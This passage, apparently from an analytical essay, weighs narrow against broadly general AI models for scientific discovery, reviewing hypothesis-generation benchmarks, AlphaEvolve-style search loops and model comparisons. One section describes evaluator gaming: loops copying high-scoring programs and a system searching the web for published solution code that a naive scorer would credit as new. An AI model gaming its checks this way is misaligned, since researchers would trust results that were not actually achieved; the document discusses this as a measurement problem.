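A tool can widen the range of proteins that biologists study and still narrow science as a whole, if it draws researchers into protein science from fields where AI has less to offer. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such an effect in 41.3 million papers from across the natural sciences (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). Scientists who used AI had consistent professional advantages, but science covered a narrower range of topics as research using AI moved towards the areas with the most data. This research also led to less follow-on engagement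 between researchers. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI tools seem to automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

This is a serious problem for the claim that narrow tools are enough, because such tools work best in the areas with the most data. A scientist who chooses a problem to suit the available tool may pass over a more important one that has no dataset. But the study covers several eras of AI, including the recent one of large language models, so it can't show that broadly general models would avoid the problem. Language models may also favour well-studied topics, because there is more text about them. Sourati and Evans's program also shows that a narrow system can be designed not to follow the crowd.

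### The parts of a hypothesis that people supplied

A complete hypothesis includes a question, a particular link or candidate proposed as the answer, a reason to believe that answer, and a reason it matters to somebody. The table shows which of these parts came from people and which came from narrow systems.

| System | What people chose first | What the system supplied | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
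| A-B-C programs | The disease and the kinds of term to search | A ranked list of indirect links | Whether the effect would help or harm, and why |
| Word vectors | The property, such as thermoelectricity | A ranking of materials | The physics, and whether the material was practical |
| Sourati and Evans's network | The property and the value of β | A ranking that could favour neglected links | A test of whether the link was real |
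| The halicin network | The bacterium and what to measure | A score for each molecule | The choice of halicin and its mechanism |
| AlphaFold | The question and the protein | A predicted shape | Experimental checks and the biological meaning |

In each case, people posed the question, such as which materials are good thermoelectrics, and the system ranked or generated candidate answers. Those answers could be new and valuable, as halicin was. None of these systems produced a new concept or theory, and none selected a problem because of its importance.

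The record also weakens the argument that broad models are needed to find links between literatures that nobody has read together, since a program can find them by counting words. General knowledge is more likely to help with what Swanson did himself, which was to see why fish oil deserved attention when dozens of other substances shared as many terms with the disease.

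## How far hypothesis generation splits into checkable steps

Swanson reached his hypothesis about fish oil in separate steps. If most hypotheses can be reached this way, scientists could use a different tool for each step and check each result before going on, so no single system would have to handle the whole problem.

### A background plus inspirations

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit attempt at such a split in *MOOSE-Chem*. They assume that most chemistry hypotheses combine a research background with one to three "inspirations". The background is a question, often with a short survey of existing methods. An inspiration is a piece of knowledge, represented in practice by a paper, that nobody had connected with the question in that way. Their example from computer science is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Its background is multi-layer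 logistic regression, and its inspiration is the chain rule from calculus.

This resembles Swanson's A-B-C pattern, but it allows several inspirations and doesn't need a chain of papers to link them to the question. The formula is

P(h | b) ≈ Π_j P(i_j | b, h_(j−1), I) × P(h_j | b, h_(j−1), i_j)

- P(h | b) is the probability of reaching hypothesis h from background b.
- I is the literature available to search, and j counts the inspirations from 1 to k.
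- The first factor is retrieval, the probability of picking the right next inspiration, i_j, given the background and the partial hypothesis so far, h_(j−1).
- The second factor is composition, the probability of combining that inspiration with the rest to get the next version of the hypothesis, h_j.

Suppose a hypothesis needs two inspirations, and for each one a system retrieves the right paper 50 percent of the time and then combines it correctly 40 percent of the time. Its chance of reaching the hypothesis is (0.5 × 0.4)², or 4 percent. For simplicity, this formula assumes that the inspirations arrive in a fixed order and that each step depends only on the current partial hypothesis, regardless of how the system reached it.

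Because the search produces many candidates, Yang and colleagues add a third step, ranking. They argue that a system with perfect retrieval, composition and ranking would be perfect at discovery, if someone gave it the question. This is close to Simon's view of discovery as search, expressed in terms of probabilities.

### One rediscovered result

To test the method, PhD-level chemists split each of 51 papers from 2024 into a background, inspirations and a hypothesis. Nearly all the papers came from *Nature*, *Science* or *Nature*'s sister journals. The task for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, was to recover each hypothesis from its background.

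One of the papers was about adding deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to ring-shaped organic molecules.

1. The background was that the best existing methods used an electric current to drive the reaction.
2. The three inspirations were ruthenium as a catalyst, an electrode doped with nitrogen, and heavy water as the source of deuterium.
3. The published hypothesis was that a nitrogen-doped ruthenium electrode would add deuterium efficiently in heavy water.
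4. The system proposed ruthenium nanoparticles in nitrogen-doped graphene, with deuterium from both heavy water and deuterium gas. It also proposed palladium-coated membranes, machine learning to adjust the reaction as it ran, and particles 2 to 4 nanometres across.

An expert gave this proposal 3 out of 5, mainly for the ruthenium and the heavy water, and thought the suggested level of nitrogen was worth investigating. It didn't explain how the ruthenium would pass deuterium to the molecules. A chemist who received the proposal would also have had to work out which of the extra parts mattered.

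GPT-4o was good at retrieval. It started with 3,000 papers, and in each round it read the titles and abstracts in groups of 15 and kept three papers from each group. After two rounds, it had kept 4 percent of the papers, including 87 percent of the right ones. After four rounds, about five papers were left, and it had kept 52 percent of the right ones.

The system did less well on the complete process. The table gives the expert score for the system's best hypothesis on each of the 51 papers, first when it received only the correct inspirations and then when it had to find them among 300 papers. A score of 3 means the hypothesis used two key points of the published one in a similar way.

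| Expert score | Correct inspirations supplied | Search of 300 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 |

The number scoring at least 3 fell from 43 to 21. Even 21 is a high estimate, because GPT-4o chose the hypotheses the experts saw by comparing them with the published answer. A scientist with a new question has no published answer and would have to rely on the ranking step, the weakest of the three. When GPT-4o rated the published hypotheses alongside the generated ones, the published ones came on average 65 percent of the way down the list. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may rank badly, that the generated hypotheses may have had more detail or included claims that they were novel, or that some may really have been better. Nobody tested the generated hypotheses in a laboratory, so it isn't clear which explanation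 is right.

### The same split in twelve disciplines

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the split to 1,386 papers in twelve disciplines, from physics to law. This time a language model divided up the papers. Five PhD students checked its work on 62 of them and found no major errors in 91.9 percent and no errors at all in 82.3 percent.

For retrieval, each model chose three papers from a set of 75, of which two or three were right. GPT-4o did best, finding 45.7 percent of the right papers, compared with 4 percent for random choice. Its rate was 75 percent in energy science but only 35 percent in physics. On composition, the best model, Qwen Plus, earned only 57 percent of the available marks even when given the correct inspirations. On ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the published hypothesis above an alternative in 82 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4o did so in 60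 percent. Some smaller models were useless as judges. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, contradicted itself on 92 percent of pairs when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two hypotheses.

Retrieval improved quickly with size and then levelled off. Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters kept 12, 38 and 45 percent of the right papers. In a sample of 100 retrieval errors, 56 percent came from judging papers by overlapping words in titles and abstracts, and 23 percent came from missing useful papers in other disciplines that used different terms. Knowledge of several fields ought to prevent the second kind of error, but these models made it even though they were trained on text from many fields. Liu and colleagues think the training text covers each field densely but contains few links between fields.

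### The cost of searching

*MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) makes the boldest claim for splitting hypothesis generation into steps. If a hypothesis needs three inspirations from a literature of ten million papers, there are (10⁷)³, or 10²¹, ordered combinations to consider. Looking for one inspiration at a time means going through the ten million papers three times, or 3 × 10⁷ papers in total. Yang and Bing then arrange the papers in a tree where each branch divides into at most 15 smaller ones. A model that always chose the right branch could reach any of the ten million papers in about six choices, since 15⁶ is roughly 11 million. The number of choices would then grow only with the logarithm of the number of papers.

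The paper describes this as the best case, and its results were far from it. The tree in the experiment held 3,035 papers, so perfect choices would have found the right one in about three calls to the model. The search took 68 calls on average, which is still about two-thirds fewer than the 218 needed by a method that worked through every group of papers. But the right paper was on average the 813th the search reached, and a random order would have put it around 1,518th.

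The figure of 10²¹ also exaggerates the difficulty of proposing a hypothesis in a single step, because neither scientists nor language models try combinations blindly. But success does fall quickly as a hypothesis needs more inspirations. Yang and Bing tested a 32-billion-parameter model on proposing whole hypotheses from the background alone, and on retrieval and composition separately. The last column of the table below multiplies the single-step success rates to show how often every step would succeed on the first try if the steps were independent.

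| Inspirations needed | Whole hypothesis in one go | One retrieval | One composition | All steps at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.46% | 27.84% | 18.88% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1.17% | 25.48% | 22.53% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 0.23% | 24.22% | 25.75% | 0.02% |

The split does worse in every row, even though the model chose from only 15 papers at each retrieval. The comparison is rough because the rates are averages over different sets of attempts, but it suggests that splitting a hypothesis doesn't help if the model gets only one try at each step. The split helped Yang and Bing because they could compare each step with the published paper, discard the failures, and train a smaller model on the successes.

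### What a checker adds

Suppose a research task has five steps, and a model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. With one try per step, it completes the task 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). Making the steps narrower doesn't raise that rate unless it also makes them easier.

If a perfect checker follows each step and each step gets three independent tries, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.3³ of the time, or 2.7 percent. The whole task succeeds 0.973⁵ of the time, or 87 percent. If the checker could judge only the finished result, three complete runs would produce at least one success 42 percent of the time. Splitting the task helps because the checker can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

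The checker has to be good, however. If it accepts every right answer but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones, the chance of getting a step right is

0.7 × [1 + 0.3(1 − f) + (0.3(1 − f))²]

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that all five steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 10 percent | 73% |
| Half | 37% |
| All | 17% |

A good checker can partly replace a better model. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete the task 85 percent of the time if it had five tries at each step and a checker tested each one. That is almost as often as the stronger model with three tries.

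All this assumes that the tries are independent. If the model always solves 70 percent of steps and never solves the others, its average is still 70 percent but extra tries add nothing. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Yang and Bing drew about 9,500 one-go hypotheses for each of 109 papers and compared them with hypotheses that their own system had composed from the correct inspirations. For only 38.5 percent of the papers was any of the 9,500 at least as good, and by then further sampling was barely helping. (The experiment shows the value of having the right inspirations more than it shows that their system would find them.)

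### Loops that propose and score

Some parts of mathematics and computing have nearly perfect checkers that take almost no compute. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch paired a language model that wrote short programs with an evaluator that ran and scored them. It found a set of 512 points for the eight-dimensional cap set problem, which asks how many points fit in a grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before that had 496 points.

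AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, extended the idea to longer programs and many more problems. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works.

1. People write an evaluator that turns any solution into a number. They also supply a starting program and a description of the problem, with suggestions for beating the best known result.
2. The system takes some earlier programs from a database and shows them to a language model with their scores.
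3. The model proposes changes to one of the programs.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The program goes into the database, and the cycle starts again.

Google described a related system for scientific software in 2025. Scientists choose a task with a measurable score, and a language model writes and rewrites the code while a tree search decides which versions to develop. The system produced 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-designed methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast. These tasks are closer to everyday science than cap sets, but people still had to define what counted as a good forecast.

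AlphaEvolve used Google's frontier models, so its results don't show how much came from the models and how much from the evaluator. Wang and colleagues ran a similar loop with a single open model of 8 billion parameters. One of their problems was to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve, in the table, is an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve.

| System | Language models | Sum of radii |
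|---|---|---|
| Best human result | None | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Six closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.63598283 |
| ThetaEvolve | One open model, 8 billion parameters | 2.63598308 |

The small model also improved AlphaEvolve's bound on an autocorrelation problem by lowering it from 1.503164 to 1.503133. It wrote 512 candidate programs in each round. In some runs, Wang and colleagues also used the scores to train the model while it worked, which gave better results than the loop alone. The trained model also made faster progress on other problems.

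TTT-Discover, from early 2026, likewise trained a model during the search. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It set records on several problems, including one posed by Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

So with a good checker and enough attempts, a small model can match or beat results from much stronger ones. But the gains were tiny. ThetaEvolve's packing is about 0.005 percent better than AlphaEvolve's, and it came after AlphaEvolve had shown that the human record could be beaten. Wang and colleagues also didn't run a frontier model in their loop, and one might have done even better or needed fewer attempts. Their small model had learned from the outputs of a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1, and a cap like Aguirre's would count that model's training compute too.

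### When the checker rewards the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues say that the evaluator must be "unhackable", which was hard to achieve even for the problems they worked on. One widely used evaluator for circle packing lets circles overlap by up to a millionth. Across 26 circles, that could add up to 0.000026 to the total, about a hundred times ThetaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve. Wang and colleagues therefore shrank their circles slightly to satisfy the strict rule against overlap. The evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers published for an autocorrelation problem contained typos, so it scored a different problem from the intended one.

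A model can also score well without making progress. Once a loop has found a strong program, copying it gets a high score and most changes lower the score, so Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for any program already in the database. More recent systems can also search the web. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes one such system and includes logged queries for ThetaEvolve's published circle-packing code. Searching for the code doesn't prove that the system copied it, and scientists build on published work too. But an evaluator that only adds up the circles' radii would give a downloaded packing the same score as a newly discovered one.

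These were problems in mathematics, where someone could read the evaluator and find the mistake. In drug discovery, a simulation may overrate molecules that fit a protein in the model but fail in a cell, and discovering the error may take months of laboratory work.

### Fields without a cheap checker

In many fields, nobody can easily score a new hypothesis. Alkan and colleagues write that evaluators in biomedicine often compare a hypothesis with databases of known links between genes and diseases, while those in the social sciences ask whether it fits existing theory. Evaluators can use a database of known links to recognise a rediscovery, but not to confirm a link that nobody has found yet. Judging hypotheses by their fit with existing theory penalises any that would overturn it.

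The alternative is to ask experts, but they disagree. In *MOOSE-Chem*, a third chemist rechecked 48 scores and matched the first expert's score exactly in only 44 percent of cases, though the two were within one point in 85 percent. These experts could compare each idea with the published hypothesis, which is much easier than judging an untested idea. Language models are cheaper judges but more lenient. GPT-4o usually scored hypotheses one or two points higher than the experts did. A lenient judge accepts many wrong answers, which in the five-step calculation removes most of the benefit of extra tries.

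Scientists can always run the experiment, but each try takes time. A step that succeeds 70 percent of the time needs 1.39 tries on average if three are allowed, so five steps need about seven. The whole task then takes about seven minutes if each test takes a minute, but three and a half years if each takes six months. A better first guess matters much more when tests are slow, so that is where a stronger model would help most, whether its strength comes from breadth or from deep knowledge of one field.

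### Who chooses the problem and designs the split

People chose the problem in all of these systems. The formula in *MOOSE-Chem* starts from the background b and has no term for deciding that b is worth studying. In AlphaEvolve, people also write the evaluator and suggest directions. Wang and colleagues report that these suggestions can change the results considerably.

The benchmarks make the problem look easier than it was, because their designers worked backwards from successful papers. Yang and Bing give an example about microglia, immune cells in the nervous system, after a spinal cord injury. The question was how to help these cells survive "by regulating lysosomal integrity and autophagy flux" (lysosomes are the compartments in which a cell breaks down waste, and autophagy is the process that delivers it). The two inspirations were a review of damage to lysosomal membranes and a paper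 linking autophagy to the production of lysosomes. The system ranked them 12th and 1st out of 3,035 papers, but the question already contained the main ideas of both, so the scientists who first suspected that lysosomes mattered had already done much of the work.

Even identifying a paper's research question takes interpretation. *MOOSE-Chem* mentions the same deuterium paper twice, and in one place it gives the question as how to obtain deuterium gas, although the chemists were adding deuterium to molecules.

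The benchmarks also leave out research that failed. Every question in them has a published answer, built from papers in the collection that the model searches. A working scientist doesn't know whether a question has an answer, or whether the evidence needed to answer it exists yet. Sometimes nobody has run the experiment that would produce that evidence.

### General models in narrow jobs

Retrieving a paper or editing a program is a narrow task, but most of these tasks were done by broadly general language models. GPT-4o performed all three steps in the original chemistry experiments. Such a model may draw on its wider knowledge, as the services Drexler describes do, so its success on a narrow step isn't evidence that a narrow model could do the same.

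Yang and Bing come closest to testing this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model specifically for retrieval and composition, using more than 100,000 papers, mostly from biology, chemistry and medicine. The model picked the right inspiration out of 15 papers 54 percent of the time, up from 28 percent before the training. That was level with Gemini 3 Pro and slightly better than GPT-5.4. But when the 14 wrong papers were all chosen at random, it scored 79 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91 percent.

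The gap in composition was much larger. The small trained model averaged 5.0 out of 12, compared with 7.8 for GPT-5.4. Yang and Bing also counted how often, in 200 test cases, their search put the right paper in its first 50 results and a model given that paper then wrote a hypothesis scoring at least 8. This happened in 0.5 percent of cases when the small model wrote the hypothesis and 16 percent when GPT-5.4 did. A small specialised model may be enough to find a promising paper, but working out what to do with it still seems to need a stronger model. GPT-5.4 is both larger and broader than the small model, so the comparison doesn't show which property helped. The small model also started out broad, as a general language model that Yang and Bing then trained on science.

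## Whether general models outperform specialised ones on the same scientific task

Like the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Yang and Bing's small model, most comparisons between general and specialised models are flawed because the general model is usually also larger, newer and more heavily trained. The results are also inconsistent, since general models clearly outperform specialised ones on some scientific tests and do much worse on others.

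### Reading laboratory evidence

The widest recent comparison, *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. It comes from researchers at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of general models. They released the test (SEE) in August 2026 and have since revised it to include newer models.

Experts wrote the questions from published papers and their own laboratory data. Each question comes with experimental evidence, such as a microscope image, a spectrum or a Western blot (an image showing which proteins a sample contains), and the model has to work out what that evidence supports. The researchers removed or rewrote any question that a model could answer from the text alone. Answers receive no partial credit.

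The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for the four science-specialised models. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 percent, while the best specialised model, Intern-S2, scored 32.8 percent. Han and colleagues point to a similar result in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, which found that general models did better than specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

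The four specialised models all belong to the Intern family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so their average is weak evidence about specialised models as a class. Few other science models can read images. The general models' scores ranged from 17.6 to 54.9 percent, a much wider spread than the 12-point gap between the two averages. Intern-S2 beat eight of the general models. One of the eight, Claude Opus 5.5, refused 500 questions, which were counted as wrong, but answered 56 percent of the others correctly.

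### Size, age and training

The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and came last of 28 models, with 16.3 percent. Intern-S2, a later model with 397 billion parameters, scored twice as high.

Parameters are a poor measure of scale here, though. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Intern-S1-Pro by expanding a smaller model and training it on another 6 trillion tokens (word fragments and pieces of images). Only about 22 billion of its parameters are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, so this stage took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, on top of the compute used to train the smaller model. The leading general models of early 2025 used at least ten times as much compute as this stage.

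A model's age and training strongly affect its score. Moonshot AI's general model Kimi rose from 25.6 percent in version K2.6 to 38.7 percent in version K3, and the Intern family improved by even more between Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2. Both gains exceed the 12-point gap between general and specialised models. Because the two groups also differ in age, that gap is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation.

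When Han and colleagues asked the same questions without the images, the models in this table rarely declined to answer, which suggests a weakness in the specialised models.

| Model | Type | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 54.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | General | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| Intern-S2 | Specialised | 32.8% | 20.7% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | General | 25.3% | 21.5% |
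| Intern-S2 Preview-35B | Specialised | 22.0% | 14.2% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Specialised | 16.3% | 15.6% |

Without images, Intern-S2 did as well as Qwen3.8 Flash. Intern-S1-Pro gained less than one point from seeing the evidence, so its main weakness on this test seems to be in using images. In three of the four specialised models, about 40 percent of errors came mainly from answering with familiar science instead of what the image showed, compared with a median of 21.5 percent across all 28 models. Heavy training on scientific facts might encourage such errors, but their share was only slightly higher in the fourth specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, than in the general models.

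Intern-S1-Pro's score is unlikely to be due to a lack of general knowledge. Zou and colleagues report that it got 86.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 85.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes an earlier model in the family that combined general reasoning with more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data. These models are specialised in that their developers gave them a lot of extra scientific data, but they are also broad, so SEE mostly compares broad models with one another.

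The models averaged 32.0 percent on questions that combined two or three sciences and 38.6 percent on the rest. The general models had also been trained on all three sciences, so this gap isn't clear evidence that breadth helps. Han and colleagues state that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in scale, training or settings.

### The same specialised model on other tests

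Intern-S1-Pro came last on SEE, but it had beaten leading general models on several tests in its developers' own report from March 2026.

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
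| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| SFE | Scientific images and raw data | 52.7 | 47.5 | 58.9 |

The specialised model did best at predicting something from a molecule or a sequence, which is close to what narrow systems do. Gemini 3 Pro did better on most of the image tests, in line with the SEE results. Zou and colleagues had also trained their model on more than 100 specialised tasks, including the biology data behind the first row, so its lead partly reflects that training. A researcher who needs those predictions would still be better off with the specialised model than with GPT-5.2. Google and OpenAI have released much stronger general models since then, so the size of the lead is probably out of date.

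Zou and colleagues, by contrast, claim that a sufficiently large general model, trained jointly on general and specialised material, can beat specialised models at their own tasks. To support this, they compare the general model Intern-S1-Pro with a model trained only for biological sequences, using the same underlying biology data for both. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 on 21 tasks, and the biology model 39.24.

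Intern-S1-Pro outscored the biology model on 17 of the 21 tasks, but nearly half of its total lead came from two of them. In predicting how strongly a protein fluoresces, it scored 78.14 and the biology model scored 2.57, which suggests that the biology model had barely learned the task. In predicting enzyme function, the scores were 72.70 and 19.79. Without these two tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averages 50.0 and the biology model averages 42.2. The biology model was much better at sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.09 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.50.

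This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of breadth than SEE does, because the biological information was the same. But Intern-S1-Pro was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the biology data in more fluent language. They credit both its size and its stronger general reasoning, either of which could have produced the result without training in chemistry or earth science.

They also found that training a model on a mixture of scientific data, which are rigid and repetitive, and ordinary text, which is varied, can make it worse at handling both. To prevent this, they put different instructions at the start of the two kinds of example so that the model could tell them apart.

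One argument for expecting breadth and scale to go together is that each science has its own notation, knowledge and ways of reasoning, much like a language. In machine translation research, a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as one for a single pair. If science is similar, a developer can't add many fields to a small model without losing depth, and a cap on compute would indirectly limit breadth.

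### Predicting neuroscience results

Small and specialised models have done well on some tasks that involve a lot of knowledge. BrainBench, a test from March 2024, measures whether someone can predict the result of an experiment. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, 2024) took abstracts published in a neuroscience journal in 2023 and made a second version of each with a different result. One version might report that activity in a brain region increased and the other that it decreased. The test-taker had to pick the real one.

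The researchers scored the language models by perplexity, which measures how surprising a passage is to a model:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here t is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. A model that assigned every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

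In tests by Luo and colleagues, language models averaged 81.4 percent on 200 test cases, while 171 human experts averaged 63.4 percent. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Extra training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers improved one of the small models by 3 percentage points. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than the originals. The researchers also trained a relatively small model from scratch on neuroscience papers alone, and it beat the experts too.

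That last result is the best evidence that a model can do something scientifically useful without broad knowledge. But choosing between two results is much easier than proposing an experiment, and the test may reward shallow skill. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. They had evidently learned patterns in how neuroscientists report methods and results, which may not require reasoning as a scientist does.

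The scores come from models that are at least two years old. Scientists can't test most of today's leading general models in the same way, because the method needs a model's exact probabilities and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. So it is unclear how much better a frontier model would do.

### Reading the literature with a small model

OpenScholar, a system for answering questions about scientific literature, combines a model of only 8 billion parameters with a collection of 45 million papers (Asai, He and colleagues, November 2024).

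1. It searches the collection and the web for relevant passages and ranks them.
2. The language model drafts an answer with citations.
3. The model criticises its own draft, and searches again if something is missing.
4. It revises the answer and checks that the cited passages support the claims.

OpenScholar, a small model, answered questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine 5 percent more correctly than GPT-4o, a much larger general model. GPT-4o invented 78 to 90 percent of its citations, while OpenScholar's were about as accurate as those of human experts. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, and Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026) gives the final lead over GPT-4o as 6.1 percent.

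Much of the advantage came from the search system. When Asai and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same system, its answers became 12 percent more correct, which put it ahead of the small model. Scientists preferred the answers from GPT-4o with the search system to ones written by experts 70 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the small model and about 31 percent for GPT-4o without the search system. Length may have influenced them. Answers from OpenScholar's two versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

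The small model was trained on examples from Llama 3.1 70B, a general model nearly nine times its size, running the same system. The result shows that a small model can do this job well after learning from a larger model's examples.

Ai2 helped develop OpenScholar, and its announcement *Now in Nature* (2026) still argues that general systems cite irrelevant work or invent sources. That was a fair description of GPT-4o working from memory, but newer general models can search too. In SEE, web search and a code tool raised Qwen3.8 Flash's score from 36.6 to 45.5 percent, while GPT-6 Astra, which already scored 53.7 percent, gained only 0.1 points. Across eleven models, looking up facts accounted for nearly half of the corrections that Han and colleagues traced to the tools. Search can give weaker models some of the knowledge that a larger model already has, which makes built-in breadth less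 important.

### General ability and ideas

Unlike those two tests, LiveIdeaBench (December 2024) asks models to propose new scientific ideas from very little context. A changing panel of other language models scores the ideas. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024) reports that a model's score on this benchmark was not strongly linked to its score on tests of general ability. The paper suggests that developers may need to train models for idea generation separately, for example by rewarding varied associations.

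This weakens the assumption that a more capable general model will automatically have better ideas. But it is only indirect evidence about breadth, because a model can know many fields and still reason badly. Language models also tend to judge hypotheses leniently, as the chemistry experiments showed, and nobody tested these ideas in a laboratory. Today's leading models are much stronger than those of 2024, and the link between capability and the quality of ideas could be closer among them.

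### A cancer hypothesis from a larger specialised model

The best-known hypothesis from a specialised language model came from Cell2Sentence-Scale, which Google and Yale University released in October 2025. The model has 27 billion parameters and builds on Gemma, Google's family of open general models. *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B* describes how the researchers turned each cell into a "sentence" by listing its genes from most to least active, so genes X, Y and Z with activity levels of 5, 2 and 9 become "Z X Y". The model was trained on more than 50 million human and mouse cells, as well as biological text.

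*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes the problem that researchers gave the model. The immune system can't detect many tumours because the cancer cells display too few antigens, the protein fragments that would reveal them. A signalling protein called interferon makes cells display more antigens, but some tumours contain too little of it to have much effect. The researchers wanted a drug that would strengthen a weak interferon signal and do little where there was no signal.

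The model simulated more than 4,000 drugs in patient samples with a low level of interferon and in isolated cells with no immune context. It predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, would greatly increase antigen display in the patient samples and have almost no effect in the isolated cells. Nobody had reported this effect before. Between 10 and 30 percent of the model's other suggestions were already known from the literature.

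The researchers then tested the prediction in human neuroendocrine cells, a cell type absent from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen display, a low dose of interferon had a modest effect, and the two together increased it by about 50 percent. This is a success for a specialised model, although the result comes from cells in a dish and may not carry over to patients. Azizi and Perozzi give laboratory results for only this drug, so the share of the new suggestions that would work is unknown. People had also specified the kind of effect to look for and designed the two-part screen.

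Google attributes the result to scale. Azizi and Perozzi write that smaller versions of the model "could not resolve this context-dependent effect", and that the ability seemed to emerge only in the larger one. If so, a model focused on cells can gain a new scientific ability by growing, which would be evidence for scale and against the need for breadth. But the claim comes from the company launching the model, and it concerns one task. The model also started with some general knowledge from Gemma, and nobody has shown whether that knowledge helped.

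The scale is modest by current standards. By the same rule of thumb as before, a 27-billion-parameter model would need more than 6,000 trillion training tokens to reach Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap would allow much larger specialised models.

### The experiment that would isolate breadth

To find out what breadth contributes, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the mix of fields in their training data. For example, each model could have 8 billion parameters and be trained on 1 trillion tokens.

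| Model | Biomedical text | Text from other sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1,000 billion tokens | None |
| Mixed | 500 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Repeated | The same 500 billion tokens, read twice | None |

The researchers would need to train all three models with the same compute, then give them the same further training, tools and number of attempts at each problem. They could ask the models for biomedical hypotheses and have the best hypotheses tested in a laboratory, without telling the judges which model had produced each one.

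The mixed and repeated models would have been trained on the same biology data, so if the mixed model did better, the other sciences must have helped. Comparing the mixed and specialised models would instead show whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute should spend it on more fields or on more biology. Developers would face that choice if a regulator capped compute.

The experiment wouldn't be expensive for a large laboratory. Training each model would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and all three together would take less than 2 percent of the compute used to train a single leading model in early 2025. But models of this size may be too small to benefit from training on many fields at once, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the benefit of breadth grows with model size.

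No published study seems to have compared general and specialised models on hypothesis generation. The nearest attempt is *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), a follow-up to BrainBench that used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It compared a version trained on general web pages with versions trained only on neuroscience and a version trained on the web first and neuroscience afterwards. Training on neuroscience alone was enough to match human experts. But the task was predicting results rather than generating hypotheses, and general web pages are a poor substitute for a mixture of sciences.

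In 2024, Luo and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to change the mix of papers a model learns from, for instance by adding psychology, and measure the effect on its neuroscience predictions. But psychology is close to neuroscience, and the case for broadly general models depends mainly on distant fields. To test that case, the mix would have to include subjects such as metallurgy, where a specialist wouldn't think to look.

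## What general models contributed to recent discoveries

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence about distant fields comes from individual discoveries. A well-documented case can show which field an idea came from and whether a person or a model supplied it, but it can't show whether the model would have produced the idea with narrower training. The clearest recent cases are in mathematics.

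### Erdős's unit distance problem

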